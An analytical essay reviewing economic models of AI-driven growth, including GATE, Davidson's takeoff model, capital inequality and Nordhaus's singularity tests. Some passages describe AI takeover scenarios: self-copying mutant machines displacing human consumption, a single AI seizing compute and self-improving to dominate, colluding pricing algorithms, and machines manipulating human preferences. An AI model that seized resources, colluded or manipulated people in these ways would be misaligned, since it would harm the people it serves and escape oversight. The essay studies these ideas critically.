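| Computing power added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost per unit, relative to the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

### From computing to tasks

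AI systems can do more tasks as developers train them with more effective compute. The default assumption is that machines can do every task once a training run reaches about 10^34 effective operations, 200 million times as many as the largest run at the start of 2025. The requirement would be 10^36.5, but running a system longer on each problem can make up for about 300 times less training compute. Machines can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and once further automation begins, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 percentage points.

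A machine that can do a task still needs computing power to do it. Replacing one worker takes 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task, a figure based on early software for reading printed characters, and 10²⁴ for the hardest, based on an estimate for the human brain. The initial stock of 10²⁸ operations a year could therefore do the work of ten trillion workers on the easiest task, or ten thousand on the hardest.

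### From tasks back to money

GATE combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do limit output. It then puts the combined work and ordinary capital into a Cobb–Douglas function. Natural resources have no effect by default, though users can give them a share in that function.

Each year, a planner acting for one average household divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing between training AI systems and running them. The planner knows the whole future. To find the best plan, the program starts with 160 years of decisions, about 800 free numbers, and repeatedly nudges them in whichever direction makes the household better off over time.

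The planner does not invest everything because the household prefers consumption sooner and values an extra dollar less as it gets richer. Under the default values, if consumption were growing by 20 percent a year, the planner would postpone some of it only for a return of about 34 percent a year or more.

### The default run

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes the results of the default settings. In 2025 the planner invests $25 trillion in AI, or 24 percent of world output. The world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Annual growth exceeds 20 percent when machines can do 30 percent of tasks, and exceeds 30 percent when they can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent.

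Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), put initial investment slightly lower, at nearly $20 trillion a year. It also reported that even with conservative assumptions, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

Potlogea and Ho explain the vast investment by noting that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating all their work even one year sooner would be worth an enormous amount. But the extra speed makes each unit of computing much more expensive. By the cost formula above, the $200 billion or so that firms spent in 2024 would buy enough chips to add about 130 percent to the initial stock. Spending $25 trillion, or 125 times as much, would add only about four times as much computing.

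Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth took off so long before full automation, and concluded that bottlenecks matter less than economists think. The equations support only the narrower conclusion that growth can be fast at this stage if automation spreads very quickly, which in turn depends on the planner's extraordinary spending. If machines do unlimited amounts of 30 percent of tasks instead of 10 percent, and workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by only about 51 percent with ordinary capital unchanged. That equals little more than two years of growth at 20 percent a year. We can therefore learn little from the default run about growth in a world that invests far less.

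Potlogea and Ho think the 23 percent figure for 2027 is extremely unlikely to be right. They give several possible reasons why real investors spend so much less than the planner, including fear of future regulation and taxes, but can't say which matters most. They also acknowledge that investors may see something important that the model gets wrong.

### Cautious investors and immobile workers

GATE has three optional settings that slow things down. One accounts for firms not capturing all the benefits of their research, another makes the planner unsure how much machines will ever be able to do, and the last prevents workers from changing tasks.

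Potlogea and Ho tried all three at once. The planner acted as if only a tenth of research spending counted, and believed there was a 50 percent chance that machines would never get beyond 30 percent of tasks. When machines could do 40 percent of tasks, growth was 12 percent a year, compared with more than 20 percent in the default run. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

The research setting alone barely changed initial investment. Adding the planner's doubts cut it from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still far above the real figure. By the same calculation as before, raising the share of automated tasks from 10 to 40 percent increases output by about 95 percent if workers can move, but by only 50 percent if they can't.

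In the model, the most optimistic possibility the planner considers is always the true one, so the planner's doubts can delay automation but can never turn out to be justified. In this run, the planner becomes certain of full automation as soon as machines get past 30 percent of tasks. In a more demanding test, the planner would invest for full automation and machines would then stop at 30 percent.

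### The numbers that matter most

In the model's documentation, Epoch AI names the most important parameters: the computing needed for full automation, how far below that level automation begins, and the returns to hardware and software research. The first is extremely uncertain. It comes from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated it from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch AI considers anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations plausible. With the other settings at their defaults, the largest training run of early 2025 would have to grow by these factors:

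| Operations needed for full automation | Growth before machines can do more than 10% of tasks | Growth before they can do everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 6-fold | 60,000-fold |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 230-fold | 200 million-fold |
| 10⁴¹ | 24,000-fold | 6 trillion-fold |

The same economic equations can therefore predict automation almost immediately or only after a very long time. Nobody has observed full automation, so no data can narrow this range directly.

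The value for software research is also unclear. The paper sets the exponent for how quickly ideas become harder to find at 0.32, but the default values in the documentation imply 0.11. With the first number, making software 100 times as efficient cuts its growth rate at a given level of spending by a factor of 4.4. With the second, the factor is only 1.7. (Both figures leave out the effect of the ceiling.)

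### Davidson's model and machines that do research

Much of GATE's structure comes from an earlier simulator by Tom Davidson. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of mental tasks to AI that could do all of them. Epoch AI wrote the model's code and built a website for it, which it presents in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

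Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first and would arrive about three years later. That would require the effective compute used in training to grow about 22-fold a year. He expected it to grow at least fivefold a year and thought 100-fold was possible. The gap would be almost six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. Putting AI to work across the economy would probably take about ten years, provided that it did what people wanted.

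In Davidson's model, AI systems speed up AI research by doing part of it, but in GATE, AI progress depends on research spending, however capable the machines are. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that this assumption nearly rules out an explosion in software alone. For software to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year, the whole economy would have to grow by roughly 1,000 percent.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed GATE, thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. Even its fast scenario, with parameters at the 95th percentile, was much slower than what he considered most likely. One reason may be that GATE's default settings require at least 190,000 times as much computing to automate all tasks as to automate 20 percent of them, compared with 10,000 times in Davidson's model.

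Greenblatt's objection matters most for a post-singularity economy. In GATE, training is valuable mainly because it lets machines do more human tasks, so the planner stops training once machines can do them all. Epoch AI warns that the model probably makes poor predictions close to full automation and afterwards, when machines might do valuable work that no human can.

GATE also leaves out technological progress outside AI. Epoch AI thinks including it would speed up growth, often so much that output would become infinite at a finite date. The model's planner compares plans by adding up the benefits of consumption over time, which is hard to do when consumption has no limit. This difficulty is part of the reason the model has no finite-time singularity.

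### One household and no politics

GATE has a single household, so it can't represent some people losing their jobs while others own the machines. It has one kind of output and no wages, prices or interest rates. The model can show world output rising tenfold, but it can't show whether people in a particular job, such as accountants, could still afford rent.

The planner also probably makes the transition smoother than it would be in reality. In the model, nobody fights a war, bans a technology or builds too many data centres because a competitor is building them. The blog post *On not feeling the AGI* argues that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, and so misses the questions people should care about most if AI doesn't take off. Golub adds that AI research can do harm as well as good, for example through political instability or the loss of control over weapons.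 Firms don't pay for that harm, so a planner who counted it might want less research than the market provides.

AI systems in GATE have no goals of their own. The research organisation RAND makes a similar assumption in its simulation, but acknowledges that it is unproven. RAND compared a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI can replace them completely and is safe. It solved its growth model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World, but the median difference was only 2.6 points, so a minority of runs with very fast growth pulled up the average. RAND treats the results as an upper bound.

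An agent-based simulation would replace the planner with many households, firms and machines, each following its own rules. Some households could own machines while others lived on wages, and investors could be wrong about the future. But the modeller would have to choose a rule for every type of participant, including machines that don't exist yet. Uchiyama's market could become chaotic with only two traders, so a single run of a much larger simulation would be weak evidence.

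### A method from climate economics

Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. The best-known example is DICE, which William Nordhaus published in 1992. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces production. A planner decides how much to spend on cutting emissions. GATE has a similar feedback loop, but this one makes the economy grow faster.

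The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that climate models of this kind gave a false impression of precision, and that their equations for the damage from warming had almost no basis in theory or data, especially at high temperatures. GATE's equation linking computing to tasks has the same weakness. The problem may be worse for GATE, because climate scientists have long records of emissions and temperatures, while nobody has a comparable record of the share of tasks that machines can do.

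Climate economists also disagree about how much weight to give the future, and the same choice affects GATE. The household discounts future benefits by 5 percent a year by default, and users can set the rate anywhere from 3 to 7 percent. A benefit 30 years away counts for 41 percent of its full value at the lowest rate and 12 percent at the highest.

Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study the general pattern of automation instead of relying on its exact figures. Potlogea and Ho defend it partly by noting that some critics find it too aggressive and others too cautious, but this doesn't show that the errors cancel out. They have a better argument against people who are certain that growth can't speed up. They added key features of AI to a standard economic model, chose values from the available evidence, and found large accelerations in most of their runs. A confident sceptic should be able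 to say which assumption is wrong. Potlogea and Ho are just as critical of anyone certain that explosive growth will happen.

The modelers were reluctant to keep adding obstacles until the results looked reasonable, because doing so might build in the answer they wanted. But leaving the obstacles out by default is also a choice, and it produces the most dramatic figures.

Golub thinks the equations are worth having because they give people "a starting point to argue about". But he also wanted a much simpler version that isolated one main idea, since he didn't come away with one he could explain briefly to a colleague. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, written about a year after the release, describes a model with more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method and optional settings that can make it especially unstable. A user who gets a surprising result may therefore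 struggle to tell whether it comes from an assumption about the economy or from the program's failure to find the best plan.

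## Ownership, machine buyers and other things the models hold fixed

GATE's single household owns every machine, consumes whatever it doesn't invest, and never changes its tastes. The owners and consumers in most of the other models are also human, though this assumption is usually unstated. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that such assumptions determine the models' results.

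Kulveit thinks the mathematics in such papers is usually right. The hard part is reducing a complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. A model of an ordinary economy can leave out who controls the police and whether buyers are human, because neither changes much from one decade to the next. Both could change once machines exceed people at mental work, and a model that leaves them out can't show the effects.

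### Two households that live on capital

If wages shrink to almost nothing, people have to live on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask how income would then be divided. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without end, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated capital faster than the number of workers grew, returns on capital fell and wages rose. Once machines can produce without workers, this correction disappears.

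In the machine economy from earlier, each machine produces a third of a machine each year, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Suppose two households start with one machine each and have no wages. One saves 25 percent of its income and the other saves 35 percent, so their holdings grow by 3.3 and 6.7 percent a year.

| Years | Machines, 25% saver | Machines, 35% saver | 35% saver's share of income |
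|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 5.2 | 25 | 83% |
| 100 | 27 | 635 | 96% |
| 200 | 705 | 403,000 | 99.8% |

Suppose the economy still needs workers, both households work, and output follows a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour earns two thirds of income. Starting incomes, saving habits and depreciation are the same as before. The return on capital falls as capital accumulates, and both households earn the same wages, which make up most of their income. The thriftier household ends up with 62 percent of the capital but only 54 percent of the income, and the gap stops growing.

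Real households would start much further apart. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well above 0.9, since the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of them and the poorer half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

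Returns would probably differ between investors too, because small savers can't buy into most private companies, which held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment for workers who have too little of it.

Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up owning the wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if saving rates and opportunities are equal, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, eventually own almost everything. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet part of a fortune on a coin toss that either triples the stake or wipes it out. Betting everything has the highest average return, 50 percent a round, but almost certainly ends in ruin. Betting half typically leaves the fortune where it started, because each win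 doubles it and each loss halves it. Betting a quarter, the Kelly amount, typically makes it grow by about 6 percent a round.

They recommend a progressive worldwide tax on capital. In the example, an annual tax of 3.3 percent on the thriftier household's machines would keep the gap from growing, though it would also slow the economy. The tax has to be worldwide because owners can move. An investor might start with equal amounts of capital at home and in a low-tax country, then send all new investment abroad. The capital abroad would reach twice the amount at home in around a decade if the return is 5 percent a year, and within one year if it is 100 percent.

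The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would take all income even under these assumptions. For that to happen, he notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the return on capital would have to stay above depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, however much capital had accumulated. A shortage of land could prevent this. Fast progress could too, because each new generation of AI makes the last one less valuable.

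He is right about land, but it makes little difference to workers. In the earlier example, where land takes a tenth of income, the number of machines eventually stops growing, but if people start out doing half the work, they still end up with only about half a percent of the income. The argument from obsolescence is weaker. Machine workers in Hanson's model lose half their value every two years, and human wages fall at the same pace, because the next machine is that much cheaper.

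### Who enforces the claim

The last row of the table assumes that for 200 years nobody takes the machines from their owners. Kulveit observes that a property right is often just an entry in a database, which matters only because a state is willing and able to enforce it. Anyone who assumes stable property rights is therefore also assuming something about who governs.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Humans have to survive, remain the main owners of capital, and invest sensibly in a world of more capable minds. Someone also has to respect property claims of unlimited size, up to whole galaxies. Zvi doesn't expect all this to hold, and he quotes Yudkowsky comparing a human title deed, in the eyes of a superintelligence, to a crayon note waved at the sea. If it did hold, he agrees that extreme inequality would follow, a conclusion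 he calls "basic math".

A modeller could replace the assumption that ownership is secure with an annual probability of loss. If owners have a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, they have a 61 percent chance of keeping a fortune for 50 years, 37 percent for a century and 13 percent for two centuries. The annual probability would be difficult to estimate for a state that no longer depends on its people.

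Today's states depend on their citizens. In a comment below Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit lists the ways: human officials do the state's thinking, human soldiers and police do its fighting, unhappy citizens can revolt, and elections give them a formal say. He expects all of these to weaken at about the same time as the labour share falls. The essay *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi* similarly argues that a society that doesn't need workers has less reason to look after people, and that its existing rulers become harder to remove.

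Trammell and Patel answer that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production. A state might still listen to a person who could release an engineered virus. They also compare democracy to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and people now keep up by going to the gym. Kulveit replies that a virus endangers people much more than it endangers a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep fewer people around.

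Kulveit has the stronger argument. Threats of violence are a poor basis for property rights, and they become a worse one as the state automates. But he shows only that rulers would have less reason to respect human property, not that they would seize it. Trammell and Patel also limit their claim, saying redistribution should be easier "as long as democracy lasts".

Insecure property changes who gets the income from the machines, but it need not reduce growth, because whoever seizes them can keep investing. *The End of History?* (Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about income without equations. It argues that if superintelligent machines can work out what to produce and how, the remaining economic problem is who gets the output, which depends on who controls the machines.

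### When machines own machines

Suppose the law does hold, and it lets AI systems own property. Zvi thinks they will then end up with nearly all the capital, but that societies face an awkward choice because AI systems will find it hard to trade if they can't own anything.

The household example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose people own 999 machines and save 25 percent of their income, as before. An AI system owns one machine and reinvests 90 percent of its own earnings, so its holdings grow by 25 percent a year. It owns half the economy after 36 years and 93 percent after 50.

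Growth in world output rises from 3.3 percent a year to nearly 25 percent. Human income still grows at 3.3 percent, as it would if the AI owned nothing. A model in which machines own property can therefore still predict explosive growth, and does so even more easily. But output per person no longer indicates how people live. If production also needed land, the AI would compete for it and people could end up poorer.

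Kulveit argues that an AI system's spending on its own goals should count as consumption. If it bought telescopes to satisfy its curiosity, they would have to count in the national accounts much as a family's groceries do.

Machine buyers would also remove one of the few protections for wages. In Hanson's model, wages can keep rising with output if customers insist on human service in some jobs. Machine customers would probably not require this. If they did most of the buying, the workers' share of output would shrink along with the human share of spending.

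Machines can displace human consumption without legally owning anything. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some mutant machines copy themselves faster than ordinary ones, and buyers can't reliably tell the two apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

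In Ely and Szentes's model, prices fail to steer resources to the right machines because a mutant looks like a good machine. This contradicts the first welfare theorem, one of the best-known results in economics. The theorem says that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off.

By a rough calculation, the mutants need only a small advantage to outnumber ordinary machines. Suppose ordinary machines leave one copy each per generation, and one machine in a million leaves 1.1. Its descendants outnumber the rest after 145 generations, which is 145 years if a generation takes a year and 12 years if it takes a month. Inspectors who caught most of the mutants could prevent this, so the outcome depends on how well people can tell what a machine is doing.

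A milder case is a machine that shops on a person's behalf and may misjudge what the person wants. Hadfield and Koh explain that such errors don't disturb prices if markets are large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. If a million shopping programs are each off by 20 percent in random directions, their average is off by about 0.02 percent. But if they all run the same model and it favors one marketplace by 5 percent, the bias doesn't average out, and prices stop reflecting what people want.

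Searching more can't always make up for errors in how AI represents people. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Liang in which imperfect AI copies of people look for partners among infinitely many other copies. When enough traits matter, people in the model do better by meeting just two others in person.

### Tastes that a seller can rewrite

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares a human among far more capable machines to a five-year-old among adults. Parents can change much of what the child wants, sometimes by pressure and often by explaining consequences or offering something new. The law limits how adults may use this power, because a child can't protect its own interests. Kulveit suspects that adults may need similar protection from machines, which would be hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that people know what is good for them.

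Changeable tastes undermine claims about welfare most of all. If a shopper pays $50 for something, economists normally infer that the shopper values it at $50 or more. That inference fails if the seller created the desire. As Ruan notes, a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to produce. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) treats manipulation as an externality, a harm that one party imposes on another without paying for it, like smoke from a factory.

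Persuasion also has a lasting effect on income when people live on capital. If advertisers persuade a household in the machine economy to save 10 percent of its income instead of 25, it can no longer replace all its worn-out machines, and its holdings halve in about 41 years. Unlike a worker who overspends, this household has no wage with which to earn the money back. Trammell and Patel say that recovering from a splurge in such a world would be almost impossible, and they expect rich families to use trusts to restrict their heirs' spending. They don't consider that the heirs' advisers might be machines that are also selling them something.

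Growth depends on tastes only through saving. It would slow if machines persuaded everyone to consume more and speed up if they persuaded people to reinvest everything. Kulveit suggests that economists look at work on how parents pass on values to children, which already treats preferences as something a model can explain.

### Ten firms that are one

A model of competition has to specify how many competitors there are. AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, so the number may not mean much.

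Suppose customers will buy 100 − p units of computing at a price of p, and each unit costs 10 to supply. In the standard model of firms that choose how much to sell, a single seller charges 55, two sellers charge 40 and ten charge about 18. If the ten firms let copies of one program make their decisions, and the copies jointly restrict supply, the price goes back to 55, even though a regulator would still count ten companies.

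The higher price of computing would also raise Restrepo's ceiling on wages. This would help workers who could still sell their labor, at the expense of everyone who buys computing.

Programs may also cooperate more easily than people do. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, along with evidence from German petrol stations, which began using such algorithms in 2017. Software agents might even read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A program that can read its opponent's code can be written to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. Two such programs cooperate, and neither side can gain by switching to a different program.

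The boundaries of firms are just as uncertain. Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that companies do work themselves when managing it costs less than arranging it through the market. AI may lower both costs. If an outside contract costs 5 and managing the work internally costs 8, the company buys from outside. If AI cuts these costs to 0.5 and 0.4, the company does the work itself. Firms could grow or shrink, depending on which cost falls further.

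In the extreme case, only one agent is left. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect a strong tendency toward this outcome. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so the best AI can run on all available hardware, whereas even a brilliant person's mind is limited to one brain. An AI with a small lead could then extend it by gaining more computing power and improving itself until it dominates. They think a lasting balance between several such systems would also be bad for people.

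If there were only one agent, there would be no wages to model. GATE's output path would be much less affected, because a single planner already makes every decision in that simulator. The main difference is that the planner would no longer act on the household's behalf.

### Hardware and software instead of capital and labour

Most of the models divide production between capital, which people own, and labour, which people do. Machines used to be clearly capital because they were tools that couldn't learn a new job. An AI worker can be bought like capital, but it learns and makes decisions like labour. Kulveit notes that the division has been unclear before, since slaves in a slave economy could count as either.

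The economist Jakub Growiec replaced the division in *The Hardware-Software Model* (2019). His starting point is that producing anything takes a physical action and instructions for carrying it out. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, write this as

output = F(hardware, software)

hardware = ζN + K

software = A × (hN + ψχK).

N is the number of people and K is the stock of machines, of which a share χ are computers. A is technology, h is human skill and ψ is how skilled the programs are. The small number ζ is the physical work one person can do. Muscles and engines can replace each other within hardware, and brains and programs can replace each other within software, but hardware can't replace software.

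The older model is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. Hardware is then K and software is A × hN, which gives the usual function of capital and labour. Those two categories worked for an industrial economy because the people who supplied labour were also the only source of instructions.

In a small example of what changes when computers can think, people supply one unit of software and no physical work, each machine adds a tenth of a unit of software, and the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software is 0.5.

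| Machines | Output if only people think | Output if computers think too | Labour share if computers think too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 43% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 42% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 19.8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 183 | 0.9% |

When only people think, the limited supply of thinking keeps output from ever passing 2. If computers think too, each new machine supplies some of the instructions it needs, so output eventually grows as fast as the number of machines. Wages rise from 0.45 and level off at 1.65.

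Growiec and colleagues measured the four inputs in the United States from 1968 to 2019. Software of both kinds grew by 3.5 percent a year and hardware by 1.8 percent. Human mental work accounted for 42 percent of economic growth, digital software for 28, physical capital for 24 and manual labour for 6. When they allowed for jobs becoming less manual over time, digital software's share rose to 47 percent, so the exact split is uncertain.

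They put the elasticity of substitution between human thinking and software at 0.36, which they chose to fit average growth, the labour share and the extra pay for mental work. At that value, a shortage of either limits how much the other can add to output. If that remains true, their framework predicts growth like today's or slower. If the elasticity rises above 1 because machines can do every mental task, growth approaches the growth rate of computing, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. Data from a period when full automation was impossible can't show whether the elasticity will change.

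The framework reaches much the same conclusions as Restrepo's model, with growth tied to computing and a vanishing labour share. It better explains why the old categories worked until recently. It doesn't cover who owns the hardware, and it assumes that energy, raw materials and data never run short. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Growiec wrote that future growth will "most likely no longer benefit humanity" and that he was therefore turning to research on existential risk.

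### Ten assumptions at 60 percent

To show how much such problems matter, Kulveit supposes that a model depends on ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent.

This is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and many of them probably aren't. If people keep control of the state, for example, they are also more likely to keep their property and to have laws against manipulation. Suppose people have a 59 percent chance of keeping control. If they do, each assumption has a 95 percent chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each assumption is still about 60 percent likely to hold, but the chance that all ten hold is now 35 percent. Kulveit points out, however, that some papers combine assumptions that make each other less likely, and then the chance may be even lower than 0.6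 percent.

The calculation also treats a model as worthless if any of the ten assumptions fails. Kulveit partly anticipates this objection by defining a crucial consideration as one that can flip the result. But different results of the same model depend on different assumptions. If a result needs only three of the ten, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 22 percent.

In the discussion below the essay, one reader made this complaint, agreeing that the assumptions matter most but asking for a conclusion that fails. To the reader, machine consumers and changeable tastes didn't seem to undercut predictions of explosive output or a falling labour share. Kulveit replied by naming two works, *Capital in the 22nd Century* and a paper by Daron Acemoglu that predicts modest gains from AI. He put the odds of their central assumptions at roughly 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 respectively.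 Because these odds concern assumptions, they leave the reader's question about results unanswered.

| Result | What it needs from this section's assumptions |
|---|---|
| Output grows explosively | Somebody keeps investing, human or not |
| The labour share falls towards zero | Nothing, and machine buyers make it more likely |
| The cost of computing caps wages | Rival suppliers who really compete |
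| Demand for human service keeps wages up | Human buyers with enough to spend |
| People live well on capital | Secure property and steady saving |
| More consumption means better lives | Human buyers whose tastes sellers don't control |

The reader is right about the first two rows, and Kulveit's criticism applies to the other four. A paper can predict 30 percent growth without considering who owns the machines, but it can't then conclude that people will be rich.

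Another reader wanted market power added to Kulveit's list, because most models assume near-perfect competition and AI may concentrate the market for hardware. Kulveit sees two honest ways to proceed. An economist can include politics, military technology and whatever else might reverse the result, which is necessary for a forecast, or can study one narrow mechanism and state where it stops applying. He objects when authors or readers present a narrow model as a forecast.

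### Output that nobody benefits from

After 200 years, the less thrifty household in the first table has 705 machines instead of one and receives 0.2 percent of all income. Trammell and Patel worry about such inequality, partly because wealth brings power. Zvi would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies, if he could enjoy it in peace. They agree about the arithmetic, but no growth model can show which of them is right about what matters.

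Ruan instead proposes that something has value to the extent that it adds to people's lasting capacity to live well, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Prices, profits and GDP remain useful but partial evidence of this value. A free medical program could save millions of lives and add almost nothing to GDP, while a monopolist's price increase might raise recorded profits and leave everyone else worse off. Choosing a better price index would not solve this problem, because even a perfect index would measure only the quantity of goods.

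Ruan also doesn't let gains in one part of life make up for every loss in another. Suppose one policy triples consumption but lets machines make nearly all of people's decisions, and another doubles consumption and leaves those decisions to people. The first is better in a model that maximises consumption. Under Ruan's theory, it fails if it pushes people's control over their own lives below a minimum, however much they consume.

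The criticism is sound, but a modeller can't yet solve the proposed replacement. Ruan deliberately gives no equations and leaves open who counts, which parts of life to measure, how far ahead to look and where to set the minimums, so two economists could accept the theory and still rank the same two policies differently. For now it covers people and the planet, and Ruan says it would need revising if AI systems turned out to have welfare of their own. A machine's purchases for itself, such as telescopes bought out of curiosity, would then count too.

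## Checking the models against evidence

Since nobody has data from a post-singularity economy, economists can only check whether a model's assumptions fit what they can measure now, and whether the early part of the path it predicts resembles recent years.

Nordhaus (2017) proposed the best-known set of checks in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* The tests look for patterns that American statistics would show in the decades before growth passed 20 percent a year. He first circulated them in 2015 and published the final version in 2021. The economy passed two of the six main tests, both weakly.

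### Signs that growth is about to take off

Growth could speed up if people spent an ever larger share of their money on goods that improve and get cheaper quickly, such as computing. Average growth would then rise towards the growth rate of the sectors that make those goods. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. Spending had shifted slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percent a year. Even a shift towards those goods would not have pointed to unlimited growth, because changes in spending can't make an economy grow faster than its fastest sector.

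His six main tests concern production. If computers and software can easily replace other inputs, firms use more and more of them. The economy then comes to resemble the earlier machine economy, with output of A × K, except that A keeps rising. Output grows at

growth of A + sA − δ,

so growth speeds up as A rises. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10 percent a year, the number of workers is fixed and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth goes off his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soar, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

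| What should happen before growth takes off | American data up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1, with wide uncertainty | Unclear |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Fail |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Pass |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Fail |
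| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rose, though the share of computers themselves fell recently | Pass |
| Industries that use computers show unexplained productivity gains | No broad gains | Fail |

The last test checks whether statisticians are overlooking improvements in computers. If they are, the gains should appear in the industries that use computers.

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income. He extended the trend since 2000 and found that capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century. Both estimates extend past trends, so they will be too late if the trends speed up, as they do in his simulation.

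Newer figures improve some of these results. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that most of the pickup predates generative AI and that AI's effect on productivity is still small. Capital's share of income has kept rising. Labour's share in American business was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. Spending on information capital has risen most clearly. Spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5 percent of American GDP, or more than an eighth of private investment, according to Furman (2026) in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

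Prices look less favourable. Nordhaus's simulation depends on information capital continuing to improve relative to its price, but Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and software have become more expensive. If prices rose because demand is growing faster than chip factories can expand, as in GATE's formula for adjustment costs, the increase should be temporary and is weak evidence about long-run growth.

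### A large boom with a small effect on GDP

Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. GDP was only about 0.3 percent higher as a result, because about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom raises the estimated effect to 0.6 percent.

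Furman's earlier figures sounded far more dramatic. He calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). This compares growth in one kind of spending with growth in the total. It doesn't subtract imported chips, or allow for the growth other sectors might have had if the boom had not pushed up interest rates and electricity prices.

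The 0.3 percent figure is also weak evidence against models of machine labour, because Furman's simulation includes the demand from building data centres but leaves out anything the machines inside them produce. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### How fast the inputs are growing

The supply of computing is growing much faster than GDP. Epoch AI estimated in autumn 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better.

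The models that run on those chips are improving too. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. With loss in the usual units, this means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by 2 percent a year and now rises by 17 percent.

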